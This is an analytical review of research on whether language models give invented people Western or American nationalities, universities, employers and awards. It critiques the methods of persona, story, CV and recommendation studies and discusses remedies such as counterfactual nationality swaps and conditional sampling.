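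Some of the people in these stories would also fit Amidei and colleagues' results. A Guatemalan-born cook in Chicago, for example, is Latin American by origin and lives in a large American city. This overlap can't fully explain the difference between the studies, though, because four of Amidei and colleagues' five models made well under 1% of their people Latino. Either newer models produce more Latin Americans, or models describe different people when asked for a revealing story than when given a form with a box for race. Both studies included GPT-4o, though possibly in different versions. The stories are public, so anyone could count the Latin Americans in GPT-4o's English ones.

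The recorded origins also contain some errors. Le Jeune and colleagues checked their method by hand on 30 stories in English and French. The automated readings agreed with the human ones 86.5% of the time on average, and in most of the disagreements the software had recorded "unknown". The paper gives no accuracy figure for geographic origin, but for immigration status, the most similar attribute, the software contradicted the human reader in 13.3% of cases. With only 30 stories, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. Errors of that size could move the English percentages by several points, but they couldn't produce a result as lopsided as the one for Hindi.

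### Countries chosen to fit a set of values

A second persona study, *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), seems at first to show a much clearer Western default. Of its 93,312 fictional people, 17.5% are American and 0.23% are Chinese, while the United States has about 4% of the world's population and China about 17%. Adding up the Western countries in the published list gives roughly 45% of all personas.

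Greco and colleagues generated these people from combinations of ten attitudes in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, rather than from an open prompt. Each attitude had two to four levels. For example, a person could be very happy or not at all happy, and trust most people or nobody. For each of the 93,312 possible combinations, the model gpt-oss-20B wrote one persona and chose a country that was "plausible given the cultural profile".

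Every combination therefore counts equally, however few real people hold it. A devout person who thinks abortion is always justifiable and trusts nobody has the same weight as someone with a very common outlook. The share of personas from a country is an average over all these combinations:

share of China = (1 / 93,312) × sum of P(China | combination)

The model also had to choose a plausible country, which may not be the one where such a person most probably lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 Swedes and one in 10,000 Chinese people hold a certain combination of attitudes. Sweden is a reasonable answer because the share of people who hold it is ten times as high there. But about 10,000 Swedes and 140,000 Chinese people would hold it, so a person picked at random from this group would most probably be Chinese. A model that always named the country with the highest share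 could follow its instructions and still almost never mention China.

The rest of the list suggests that gpt-oss-20B linked certain attitudes with a handful of countries and used those countries repeatedly. Poland comes second with 8.7% of the personas, far ahead of Britain with 1.7%. France has 0.27%, slightly less than Kazakhstan and barely more than China. A general bias toward the West would hardly explain why Germany appears twenty times as often as France.

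The result still matters to anyone who wants these personas to represent humanity, because a simulated survey would include 17 Filipinos for every Chinese person. But the result isn't evidence of what the model would do if it hadn't been given the person's beliefs.

### Stories about Americans

Nguyen and colleagues' 500,000 stories are even weaker evidence of what models do when nationality is left open, because every prompt described at least one character as American. They show how often a model gives an American character a second national identity or a foreign companion.

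Countries or nationalities other than the United States were mentioned in 26,774 stories, but these words didn't always describe a character. "Mexican" may describe a restaurant, and "Jordan" may be a person's name. Searching for nationality words and assuming that foreign ones belonged to the less powerful character was right only 59% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained a version of GPT-4.1 Mini on 200 examples to identify whom each word described. On 611 hand-labelled stories, about 98% of the nationalities it assigned to characters were correct, and it found at least 98% of the characters' nationalities.

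That accuracy applies only to explicit nationalities. The method misses a character who comes "from Cairo" and doesn't count a first name such as Raj or Juan by itself. The totals are therefore lower limits on the number of foreign characters the models wrote.

The half of the prompts without a power imbalance produced only the 210 stories about immigrants mentioned earlier. The other half involved unequal pairs, such as a doctor and a patient or a star student and a struggling one. In these stories, foreign characters held the weaker position 8,919 times and the stronger one 145 times. (The totals for the two halves come to 9,260 stories, while the paper gives 9,710 overall and doesn't explain the difference.)

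The ratio of 61 to 1 is largely a result of how the prompts were written. They labeled the stronger character "American", as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", and left only the weaker character's nationality open, so nearly all foreign characters had to be in the weaker position. A foreign character could be in the stronger position only if the model wrote about someone like an Italian-American. It occasionally did, and that character usually taught a friend to cook.

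The weaker characters in these stories are the closest thing to a test of what models do when nationality is left open. About 3.6% of the 250,000 unequal pairs included a weaker character with a stated foreign nationality, most often Mexican, French or Indian. Their roles followed familiar patterns. Of the characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine, 59% were new employees learning from an American software developer. Of those from a group of countries including Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Nepal, 57.5% were patients of an American doctor.

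The label on the stronger character can't explain why Indians so often became junior programmers while Guatemalans became patients. These associations are better evidence of bias than the headline ratio. But they concern how the models portray foreigners, and a model could portray foreigners badly without making too many people Western.

### The same stories in 195 countries

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the models were just favouring whichever nationality the prompt mentioned. In the 50 prompts with unequal pairs, they replaced "American" with each of 195 countries in turn, as in "a star student from Iran". GPT-4.1 Nano wrote 30 stories for each combination, or 292,500 in total.

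Only 172 of these stories gave a character a stated foreign nationality, and it was always the weaker character. The stronger character was most often American (21 stories), followed by Dutch (six). Those 21 stories are 1.4% of all the stories with an American in the stronger position, compared with about 0.05% for the other 194 countries combined. The American stories were therefore roughly 27 times as likely to include a foreigner in the weaker position.

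The comparison is fair because the model and the situations were the same throughout. It suggests that GPT-4.1 Nano associates the United States with foreigners who need help, and doesn't make the same association in stories set elsewhere. Real immigration explains part of the difference, since the United States has more immigrants than any other country. But Germany, Saudi Arabia and Canada also have many immigrants, and they produced at most six stories each.

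The paper also argues that the older models and GPT-4.1 Nano behave alike, because 1.4% is close to the 1.8% in the first set of stories. But the 1.8% comes from dividing 8,919 by all 500,000 stories, including the half without unequal pairs. Excluding that half gives 3.6%, so the newer model wrote such characters less than half as often. The wording also changed from "American" to "from the United States", so either the model or the wording could explain the drop.

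In the follow-up, when the prompt placed the main character in Iran or Suriname, the model almost never gave the other character an American or European nationality. Specifying one character's country seems to be enough to keep the stated nationalities in a short story local, but it doesn't guarantee a good portrayal. Phrases such as "mango tree" and "bustling market" were typical of stories about developing countries, while "final exam" and "star student" were typical of stories about other countries. Some characters also had to leave home to get what they needed, such as a man from Belize who flies to Canada for medical treatment.

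### Successful countries and Olympic swimmers

Models don't always favour the West when the prompt leaves the country open. For *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues asked six models, 100 times each in August and September 2024, for a paragraph about a country "that has achieved a lot of success in recent years". Depending on the model, 57% to 100% of the answers were about Asian countries. Of 100 people in the United States who did the same task, 47% chose an Asian country and 21% a North American one.

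By contrast, the same six models favoured North Americans when Arunasalam and colleagues asked for ten famous Olympic swimmers and their countries. About 28% of the swimmers that people named were Asian, a larger share than in any model's answers. The models favoured North Americans even more in a later test that didn't ask for countries.

Neither task measures which nationality a model gives invented people by default. "Success in recent years" suggests fast economic growth, which favours Asian countries regardless of a model's general bias. A list of famous swimmers should include many Americans, because Americans have won far more Olympic swimming medals than anyone else, and the models' lists may even be more accurate than the people's.

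But the two results are evidence against the idea that models have a single preference for the West that shows up everywhere. GPT-4o was one of the six models and also one of the five that placed their personas mostly in American cities. The same model can favour Asia when asked about a successful country and the United States when asked for an ordinary person, so an audit that tests only one kind of request will miss the difference.

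The variety of answers matters as well as whether they lean Western. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that ever chose an African country as its success story, while 8% of the people did. A model that picks an Asian country 100 times out of 100 has no Western default on this task, but its answers are less varied than those of a hundred Americans.

### Which models nobody has covered here

StereoTales covers the newest models of the five studies, including GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Amidei et al. and Arunasalam et al. used models from 2024 or earlier. The 500,000 stories about Americans come from even older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. None of the five includes models released later in 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

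It would be risky to assume that newer models behave like their predecessors, or that they have improved. The StereoTales table combines all 23 models, so it doesn't show whether the American default in English weakened or strengthened between GPT-4o and GPT 5.4. Both wrote stories from the same prompts, so counting where each model's characters come from would answer that. Running the 2,844 English prompts on a newer model would extend the comparison at little cost. Le Jeune and colleagues spent about $224 to generate all of GPT 5.4's stories in ten languages.

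## Which universities, employers and prizes do models give people?

In a 2024 test, three models gave invented tech workers degrees from four famous American universities several times as often as real workers appear to hold them. This is good evidence that the models favoured famous universities, but weaker evidence that they favoured Western ones, because a model could pick Stanford for its fame rather than its country.

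Inventing a career is also a different task from recalling or recommending real people. A model could place an invented Ghanaian physicist at the University of Ghana or at MIT, regardless of how many real Ghanaian physicists it knows by name. Studies of real people show what a model has learned about the academic world, but they don't measure how that knowledge may influence the careers it invents.

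### Degrees for invented tech workers

Ranjan and Gupta (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, asked GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet to invent employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft, in jobs ranging from software engineer to vice president. In the basic prompt, they asked for a brief persona with a university and a gender. They ran this prompt twice for each of the 18 combinations of job and company, then once more with a request to consider other relevant colleges. In a separate prompt, they asked for a table of five people for each of three jobs. Each model produced 144 people, for a total of 432.

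They then counted mentions of four universities and compared them with the LinkedIn profiles of the companies' real staff. The figures below are mentions per 100 people:

| University | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 41.67 | 27.78 | 9.03 | 2.54 |
| MIT | 27.08 | 21.53 | 7.64 | 0.85 |
| UC Berkeley | 30.56 | 13.19 | 9.03 | 2.31 |
| Harvard | 17.36 | 10.42 | 2.08 | 0.60 |
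| All four | 116.67 | 72.92 | 27.78 | 6.30 |

GPT-3.5's total is above 100 because one person can have several degrees. Its figure for Stanford represents 60 mentions among 144 people, but fewer than 60 people may account for those mentions.

LinkedIn is a reasonable source, but its overall rate needs adjusting for seniority. Ranjan and Gupta give that rate as 8.56%, although their four shares add up to 6.30%. Neither figure is a fair comparison, because a third of the invented people had senior jobs, while real companies have far more engineers than vice presidents. On LinkedIn, the rate was about 7% for entry-level jobs, 17% for directors and 23% for vice presidents. Weighting each level equally, to match the invented people, gives 15.5%.

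The three models' combined rate of 72.5% is then 4.7 times the real rate, rather than the 8.5 times that the published figures imply. Gemini's rate was less than twice the real one. Its descriptions of 48 vice presidents mentioned the four universities 15 times, where the LinkedIn rate predicts 11, and chance could easily produce that difference.

Other problems with LinkedIn are harder to correct. Members who don't list their education lower the rate, and members who took only a short course at Harvard may raise it. The companies' LinkedIn pages also cover staff worldwide, including large offices in India, while an English prompt about a Microsoft engineer may suggest someone in Seattle. A persona with two Stanford degrees adds two mentions, but LinkedIn's filter presumably counts a real person with two such degrees once. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since GPT-3.5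 mentioned these universities at 7.5 times the adjusted LinkedIn rate.

All three models are now obsolete, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The study also doesn't show which employers a model would choose, because the prompts named them. A test of employers would have to let the model choose the company and distinguish where the company is headquartered from where the person works, since it is ordinary for an Indian engineer in Bangalore to work for an American company such as Google.

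### Invented professors

Conversely, a model can infer the rest of a career from a famous employer. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano write 8,000 academic CVs. For each CV, they specified one of 40 names, one of ten fields and one of four universities. The universities were Harvard and Stanford, each paired with a much less prestigious one in the same state (Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus, respectively).

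With name and field held constant, the odds that the model gave someone tenure, a permanent academic post, were about 26 times as high at Harvard and Stanford as at less prestigious universities. For example, if 10% of people at the less prestigious universities had tenure, about 74% of similar people at Harvard and Stanford would. The model also gave people at Harvard and Stanford 2.7 times as many publications and 3.8 times as many citations.

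Some of this is realistic, since researchers at Stanford do publish more than staff at a university that mostly teaches. The tenure result is unrealistic, because national figures cited by Howell and colleagues show that tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model seems to have given tenure, as one more sign of success, to people who already had a successful employer.

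In the CVs, people with Asian American, Chinese or Indian names had about a sixth of the odds of holding a doctorate from a prestigious university, compared with people with white American names. The model may have given them degrees from Asian universities that counted as less prestigious, or degrees from ordinary American ones. The first explanation would be evidence against a Western default and the second would be evidence for one, but the published coefficient doesn't show which is right. The CVs are public, so someone could find out by counting the universities in them.

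The same study's main experiment tested peer review. GPT-4o mini, acting as a journal editor, scored ten papers many times under different authors. The same paper scored about 1% lower when its author worked at one of the less prestigious universities. Because the text was identical, this small difference came from the affiliation. All four universities are American, so none of these results can show a preference for the West.

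### Is it fame or geography?

Prestige bias means favoring famous institutions over obscure ones, and Western bias means favoring Western institutions over others of similar standing. The two overlap because many of the world's most famous universities are in the United States and Britain, but a model could have either without the other.

Suppose researchers ask two models to choose a university for 100 invented Indian engineers, with four options in random order. The numbers are invented:

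| University | Prestigious? | Western? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Yes | Yes | 45 | 45 |
| San José State | No | Yes | 5 | 45 |
| Indian Institute of Technology Bombay | Yes | No | 45 | 5 |
| A little-known Indian college | No | No | 5 | 5 |

Both models pick Stanford 45 times, so a study that counted only Stanford degrees would find them equally biased. But Model A picks a prestigious university 90 times and a Western one 50 times. Model B does the reverse. The two preferences are:

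prestige preference = (Stanford + IIT Bombay) − (San José State + Indian college)

Western preference = (Stanford + San José State) − (IIT Bombay + Indian college)

Model A scores 80 for prestige and 0 for the West, and Model B scores 0 for prestige and 80 for the West. A real test would need many sets of universities, because a model might have a particular association with one of these four. It would also need a count of where real Indian engineers studied, since even a score of 0 could be unrealistic.

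Matching universities by prestige is difficult. In the 2024 QS World University Rankings, the National University of Singapore was eighth and Berkeley tenth, so those rankings alone would not explain why a model named Berkeley more often. But QS relies partly on surveys of academics and employers, who may have a Western bias. Researchers could instead match universities by how hard they are to get into, which would put the Indian Institutes of Technology near the top.

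A model might also choose IIT Bombay from a list but never name it when writing a biography freely. Researchers should therefore run a free-writing version of the test too, and record the country and standing of each university the model names.

In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) prompted three small open models as 360 simulated students from 40 countries, each asking for three master's programmes where they had a good chance of acceptance. Depending on the model, 52% to 80% of the recommendations were in the United States and Britain, which have about 19% of the 1,503 universities in the study's QS list.

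Prestige alone doesn't seem to explain this. One of the models, Mistral, recommended 85 American universities and no Indian ones, although the list contains 46 from India. Far fewer than 85 American universities ranked above IIT Bombay, India's highest-ranked university at 149th that year, so Mistral must have recommended many that ranked below it.

The zero for India could have a cause other than bias. Students looking abroad for a master's degree rarely consider India, so the models may have left it out for the same reason a sensible adviser would. The software may also have failed to match some universities' names. All three models scored zero for Brazil too, and QS lists the University of São Paulo as "Universidade de São Paulo". If the software missed such variants, it would have undercounted countries whose universities have several names.

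Shailya and colleagues also used distance to score how accessible each recommendation was, but these scores appear to contain an error. For wealthy students, their formula can't give less than about 0.135, even for a university on the opposite side of the world, yet they report an average of 0.125 for one model.

Mistral's recommendations had an average reputation score of 0.96 out of 1 for wealthy students and 0.57 for poor ones. If prestige alone explained the Western lean, the lean should be much weaker in the recommendations to poor students. Counting the recommended countries separately for each income group would be an easy way to check this.

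### Which physicists do models recognise?

Among real scientists, some regional gaps remain after researchers account for success. Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, gave three models the names of 100,000 physicists and requested each person's research areas, employers, collaborators and main contributions. A physicist counted as recognised only if the answer matched the records. The table shows the estimated number recognised per 1,000 physicists with similar citations, publications and career stage, along with the number who have a Wikipedia profile:

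| Region of employer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 32.8 | 16.4 | 10.2 | 16.3 |
| Oceania | 23.0 | 12.6 | 5.9 | 14.2 |
| Western Europe | 23.0 | 10.9 | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| Eastern Europe | 20.4 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Latin America | 12.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Africa | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Asia | 7.8 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 6.0 |

All three models recognised North Americans at least twice as often as comparable physicists in Asia, Africa or Latin America, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. They also recognised Western Europeans clearly more often than Asians and Latin Americans. The difference between Western Europeans and Africans is uncertain for GPT-4o, because the sample evidently included too few physicists in Africa for a precise estimate.

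As with the characters in English stories, North America has the clearest advantage, so "Western" is an imprecise description. In every model, Western Europe's results are closer to Eastern Europe's than to North America's, and GPT-4o recognised Western and Eastern Europeans equally often.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models may amplify existing inequalities. Their regional figures give this only mixed support, since the models mostly had about the same regional skew as Wikipedia. A North American physicist was 2.7 times as likely as a comparable Asian one to have a Wikipedia profile. The same ratio was 4.2 for Claude, 3.3 for GPT-4o and 2.5 for Gemini. For Africans, Claude's gap was a little wider than Wikipedia's, and the other two models' gaps were slightly narrower.

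Shared names may explain part of the gap for Asia. The prompt contained only the physicist's name, and many researchers are called Wei Zhang. A model that described a different Wei Zhang would fail the check even if it could have described the right one correctly. Adding each person's field or university to the prompt would show how much of the gap shared names explain. They are a less likely explanation for Africa and Latin America.

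The controls are also imperfect, because citations partly reflect where someone works. Two physicists with equal citations may not have done equally good work. If researchers in Africa have to do better work to earn the same number of citations, the table understates their disadvantage.

### Recommending and reconstructing

Besides recognizing names that users supply, models choose names when users ask for suggestions. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) tested six openly available models by asking them to recommend experts in physics. Computer Weekly reported that the models significantly underrepresented Asian scientists. This isn't quite a geographic finding, since many Asian physicists work in the United States.

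Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up? III*, extended this work to 43 models and six fields, from biology to sociology. In each prompt, they gave the model the role of a doctoral student or a recruiter in Canada, Ecuador, Germany, Japan or South Africa, then asked it for one, five or ten professors. They also varied the language, field and seniority, and ran each of the 2,160 prompts ten times on every model.

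The country in the prompt strongly affected where the recommended professors worked. The share based in the named country was about 18 percentage points higher for Japan and 30 points lower for Ecuador than for Germany. Writing the prompt in Spanish or German instead of English made almost no difference. Language mattered a great deal in the stories described earlier, but most of those prompts left the country open. Once a prompt names a country, its language probably has little further effect.

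Japan's result is hard to reconcile with a general Western default, because models easily found professors in this rich non-Western country with a large research system. Their lists for Japan were also the least varied and featured the most cited scholars. However, Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suspect that databases sometimes merge Asian researchers who share a name, which would inflate those citation counts.

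The low figure for Ecuador isn't necessarily a fault. The prompt puts the student in Ecuador but doesn't request Ecuadorian professors, and a student there might well want an adviser abroad. Ecuador also has far fewer professors to recommend than Germany.

The study can't be used to calculate an overall Western share because it measures how varied the professors' countries are with entropy, which can't detect a Western skew, and doesn't compare those countries with where scholars actually work. It also found that larger models and those with built-in reasoning were more accurate, but their recommendations weren't noticeably closer to the real population of scholars in gender, ethnicity, publications or citations.

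In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) had three models list the co-authors of 1,596 researchers in eight regions. They scored each list by the share of the researcher's known co-authors whose surnames appeared in it. With one of the two databases they used, DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.70 for highly cited researchers and 0.35 for less cited ones.

Kalhor and Mashhadi describe parts of Africa as "near-equitable". They mean that the gap between highly cited and less cited researchers was small there, not that models performed as well on African researchers as on American ones. A model that named 5% of the co-authors in both groups would be perfectly equitable by this measure. The finding also depends on the database. DeepSeek's gap for sub-Saharan Africa was not statistically significant with Google Scholar, but with the larger database, OpenAlex, its gap was significant in every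 region.

The study's matching rule is also too loose for a fair comparison of regions. To allow for different spellings, it treats two surnames as a match if they are more than 60% similar. Wang therefore matches Yang, and Li matches Lin, so a wrong answer about a Chinese researcher can easily count as correct. With a 90% threshold, DeepSeek's scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10. The advantage of highly cited researchers remains under the stricter rule, but the study provides no solid evidence about the regions for which models are most accurate.

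### The same few celebrities

Models also favour famous people when asked to name the greatest person in a role, though the names they give aren't always Western. Goethals and Rhue (2025), in *One world, one opinion?*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 questions such as "Who is the greatest writer?" in ten languages. They combined 15 roles with five adjectives and asked each question five times, collecting 11,250 answers.

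Shakespeare appeared in 88% of the answers about writers and was the most frequent choice in every language, including Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. Alan Turing appeared in 96% of the answers about computer scientists, and Adam Smith in 96% of those about economists. The ten most frequent artists and the ten most frequent physicists were all European or American. Among the ten most frequent economists, only Amartya Sen, who appeared in 13% of the answers, was not.

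Gandhi was the most frequent political figure, appearing in 71% of the answers about that role. Nelson Mandela appeared in 62%, also ahead of Churchill and Lincoln. Tagore, Rumi and Li Bai were all among the ten most frequent poets. But the same models had no Indian among their ten most frequent physicists, and a single Western default can't explain that difference between roles.

Goethals and Rhue acknowledge that there is no human benchmark for these answers. People in Delhi might also name Newton or Einstein as the greatest physicist. The answers' lack of variety is therefore clearer than their bias. If models base invented scientists and writers on the most famous real ones, the invented lives will tend to look European or American, but this study did not test whether models do this.

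### How to code an award

We found no study that counts the honours in generated biographies. The SynthBio audit reported that Western awards were overrepresented but gave no numbers. A count would be straightforward if coders had a good rule for deciding which awards are Western, but the obvious rule, classifying each award by the country of the organisation that gives it, works badly.

Classifying prizes by the organizer's country can mislead. It would make the Caine Prize for African Writing Western because a British charity runs it, even though only African writers can win. The King Faisal Prize would count as non-Western because it comes from Saudi Arabia, but many of its science winners have worked in the United States or Europe.

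Coders should therefore record who gives the award, who is eligible and who has actually won it. Here is how that would work for an invented Kenyan:

| Award | Given by | Eligible | Past winners | Code for a Kenyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize in Physics | A Swedish academy | Any nationality | Mostly scientists working in the West | International |
| US National Medal of Science | The US president | US citizens and some permanent residents | Scientists with American careers | Western, needs an explanation |
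| Booker Prize | A British foundation | Novelists writing in English, with rules that have changed | Includes Nigerians and Indians | Western but open |
| Caine Prize | A British charity | African writers | Includes Kenyans | African |

An audit has to check eligibility under the rules for the year of the award. Until 2013, the Booker was mainly for writers from the Commonwealth and Ireland, so a Kenyan could have won it in 1990 but an American could not. Since 2014, it has been open to novelists of any nationality who write in English and publish in Britain or Ireland.

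Past winners help a coder judge an award when its formal rules are vague. In 2019, the Turkish novelist Ahmet Altan won the German prize that SynthBio lists for its Turkish novelist, Tacettin Güntekin. A coder who knew this would mark the award as unusual but possible for a Turkish writer, and would object to the date instead. A lack of past winners is weaker evidence. No Kenyan has won the Nobel Prize in Physics, but a fictional biography could describe the first Kenyan to win it.

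Models also make up awards. If the name includes a country, as in "Kenyan National Prize for Chemistry", coders can record that country and note that the prize doesn't exist. A name with no country, such as "Lifetime Achievement Award", should go in a separate group, because assigning it to any country would be a guess.

Audits should report international prizes separately from Western ones. Ten Nobel laureates among 70 invented Kenyan scientists would be an absurd number, but it would mainly show that the model exaggerates success. It would be good evidence of a Western lean if ten of the scientists had the US National Medal of Science and no connection to the United States.

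## Why do models fill in Western details, and what changes that?

A model could give an invented person a Western life for several reasons, each with its own possible remedy. Other details in the infobox may lead the model to set the biography in another country, in which case changing the nationality alone isn't enough. The model may treat English as a sign that the user is American, which naming a country should correct. It may also repeat the same few characters, or lack any instruction to do otherwise. Researchers have tried remedies for most of these causes, but mainly on other tasks. Nobody seems to have removed one suspected cause and counted the Western details in the resulting biographies.

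### Changing the nationality and nothing else

Fang and colleagues came closest, because they worked with SynthBio itself. They ran a counterfactual test, which compares outputs whose inputs are identical except for one attribute. First they trained Flan-T5, a small language model from Google, to turn WikiBio's infoboxes into biographies. Then they gave it SynthBio's infoboxes in three versions:

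- The true version kept every attribute.
- The masked version left out the nationality.
- The swapped version replaced the nationality with a different one.

One swapped infobox listed the wrestler Alibek Kulibaliev as Swedish but kept his origins in Kirovskoe, Kyrgyzstan, his death in Bishkek and his place on Kyrgyzstan's national team.

Fang and colleagues then checked whether each biography mentioned the nationality or the country's name. For masked infoboxes they looked for the nationality they had removed, and for swapped ones they looked for the new one. The table gives the percentage of biographies that mentioned it:

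| Region of the nationality | True | Masked | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America (Americans only) | 93.9 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| Asia–Pacific | 85.4 | 74.2 | 58.6 |
| Europe | 83.7 | 73.2 | 48.8 |
| Africa | 80.5 | 57.3 | 43.2 |
| Latin America | 67.4 | 61.8 | 23.4 |
| Middle East (Jordanians and Qataris) | 52.7 | 42.0 | 9.0 |
| All | 80.4 | 68.4 | 45.9 |

Removing the nationality lowered the overall figure by only 12 percentage points, because other attributes often name the country, as in "Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan". Fang and colleagues' claim that the model mostly can't recover a masked attribute is true of non-binary gender, which appeared in only 5.7% of the masked biographies, but not of nationality.

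When the nationality contradicted the rest of the infobox, the model left it out more than half the time. Even when the model used the new nationality, it sometimes kept the old details. After Kulibaliev's nationality was changed to Swedish, the model described him as a Swedish wrestler but still placed him on the Russian and Ukrainian teams.

In a contrasting published example, Ottoline Werther is a German author with a degree from the University of Cologne and a Pulitzer Prize, an American award. After Fang and colleagues changed her nationality to Japanese, the model called her German-born, gave her a degree from the University of Kobe and didn't mention the Pulitzer. Changing the nationality can therefore change the university in the model's description, even when the infobox names a different one. Fang and colleagues don't count such changes, so their frequency is unknown.

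The results for individual nationalities weakly suggest a Western lean. On average, the eight Western nationalities appeared in 62% of the biographies after a swap, and the 31 non-Western ones in 41%. These averages exclude Greenlanders, who are hard to classify. In the true version, the figures were 93% and 77%, so the Western nationalities also kept a larger share of their original rate. But the non-Western figures range from 90% for Samoans to 3% for Qataris, which the distinction between Western and non-Western can't explain.

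Fang and colleagues also compared the tone of the biographies and how well they matched their infoboxes. For the swapped versions, they kept only nationalities that appeared more than 75% of the time, which raised the average from 45.9% to 80.9%. Six of the 40 passed: Chinese, Greenlandic, Laotian, Samoan, South African and Swedish. South African was the only African nationality left, and American was excluded. The comparisons showed no consistent pattern by region, but a sample this limited was very unlikely to reveal a Western one.

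This is good evidence that changing one line of an infobox doesn't change the whole biography, at least for a small model released in 2022. Newer models follow prompts far more closely and would probably mention the given nationality almost every time, but they would still have to reconcile a Swedish nationality with otherwise Kyrgyz details.

### Sampling the rest of the life

SynthBio's code drew a nationality and left the university to a language model. The code could draw the university as well, from a table of where people of that nationality and occupation really studied. It could then draw the employer from a table that takes the university into account:

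P(life) = P(nationality) × P(university | nationality, occupation, birth decade) × P(employer | university, nationality, occupation, birth decade) × …

This is conditional sampling, and the language model only writes the prose. If 5% of Turkish novelists born in the 1930s had foreign degrees, about 5% of the fictional ones would too, regardless of the model's defaults. Fang and colleagues suggest something similar for future swaps, in which researchers would also slightly change related attributes to keep the person coherent.

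Each draw has to depend on the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of Kenyan scientists have an American degree. Half of them later work in the United States, compared with 2% of the others. In total, 6.8% of Kenyan scientists work in the United States, including 1.8% who have no American degree.

Now suppose the code draws degrees and jobs separately, using the correct totals of 10% and 6.8%. Then 6.1% of the scientists would work in the United States without having studied there, more than three times the real figure, and nothing in their records would explain the move. A dataset can therefore have the right shares of Western degrees and Western jobs and still contain far too many mismatches between them.

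Finding tables to sample from is the hard part. Censuses record people's education and occupation but seldom name their university. UNESCO collects figures on students who go abroad, but not on novelists or spies. Wikidata lists universities and prizes, but only for people with an entry, who are disproportionately Western. There would be no data to sample for Andorran spies.

Nobody seems to have built a set of biographies this way. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Li and colleagues, who found that simulated American voters became less realistic as models filled in more of the voters' attributes. This is a reason to sample many attributes rather than one or two.

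Conditional sampling should work almost automatically for the attributes it covers, because the model no longer chooses them. For the same reason, its success wouldn't explain why the model had chosen Yale.

### When the prompt names no country

If a prompt doesn't mention a country, its language is often the best clue to one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested this by giving seven models 60 short prompts in English and in Mandarin Chinese. The prompts covered subjects such as unemployment insurance and legal protections for free expression, and none named a country. Wang and Suresh recorded which country's rules each answer described.

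With no further instructions, about 24% of the answers to English prompts assumed the United States. Most of the others compared several countries or stayed general. When Wang and Suresh told the models to give a single answer, the share that assumed the United States rose to 74.5%. Biographies are closer to this second case, because the model has to pick a place where the fictional person studied.

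The developers' countries don't explain the result. Under the single-answer instruction, the three models from Chinese developers assumed the United States in 81% of their English answers, compared with 70% for the four American models.

Switching to Mandarin almost eliminated the American answers. Under the same instruction, only 2.4% of answers assumed the United States, 53.3% assumed China, and most of the rest were general. One person labelled all 2,520 answers, and a second labeller agreed on 83% of a sample of 150, so the exact percentages are a little uncertain, but the effect is too large to depend on them.

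Mandarin seems to have less influence on fiction. In the Chinese stories that Le Jeune and colleagues studied, 17.4% of the characters came from North America. Someone who asks about unemployment insurance presumably needs the local rules, while a story can be about anyone. Switching to Mandarin is also awkward for a researcher who needs biographies in English, and it replaces an American default with a Chinese one.

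In other languages, the American default is weaker than in English but doesn't disappear. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, put 44 questions to 32 models in 12 languages. A typical question was "What is the national emergency phone number?", again with no country. For the 11 languages other than English, they calculated:

US bias = share of answers that include the American answer − share expected by coincidence

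Some answers match the American one by coincidence because countries often share an answer. Indonesia and the United States, for example, both have a drinking age of 21. On average, 50% of the answers included the American one, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence, so the bias was 24 percentage points. It was about 42 points for Grok 4 and close to zero for Falcon 3.

Those 24 points probably overstate the risk for biographies, because the most common fault, in 17.5% of answers, was adding the American answer to a correct local one. When asked in Korean for the international phone code, one model gave Korea's +82, then added the codes for the United States and Japan. Only 6.5% of answers replaced the local facts with American ones, as when a model answered a question in French about "the constitution" with the date of the US Constitution. Another 8.7% gave an answer that matched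 the American one but was also correct in some countries that use the language.

### How far does naming the country help?

Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated their questions with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico". They don't report how often this worked overall, but they found that more accurate models gave the American answer in a larger share of their remaining mistakes, with a correlation of 0.64 among models that were right more than 70% of the time.

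The American answer can make up a larger share of a better model's errors and still be a less frequent mistake overall, because the better model makes fewer errors. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and gives the American answer in 10% of its errors, while a better model is right 95% of the time and does so in 30% of its errors. Mistaken American answers then make up 3% of the first model's answers and 1.5% of the second's. The growing share still suggests that the American default is among the last errors to disappear as models improve.

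In Nguyen and colleagues' 195-country test, when a fiction prompt named a country, nearly all the characters' stated nationalities matched it. SynthBio shows that other details in a biography can still fail to fit the country, and nobody has measured how often that happens with current models.

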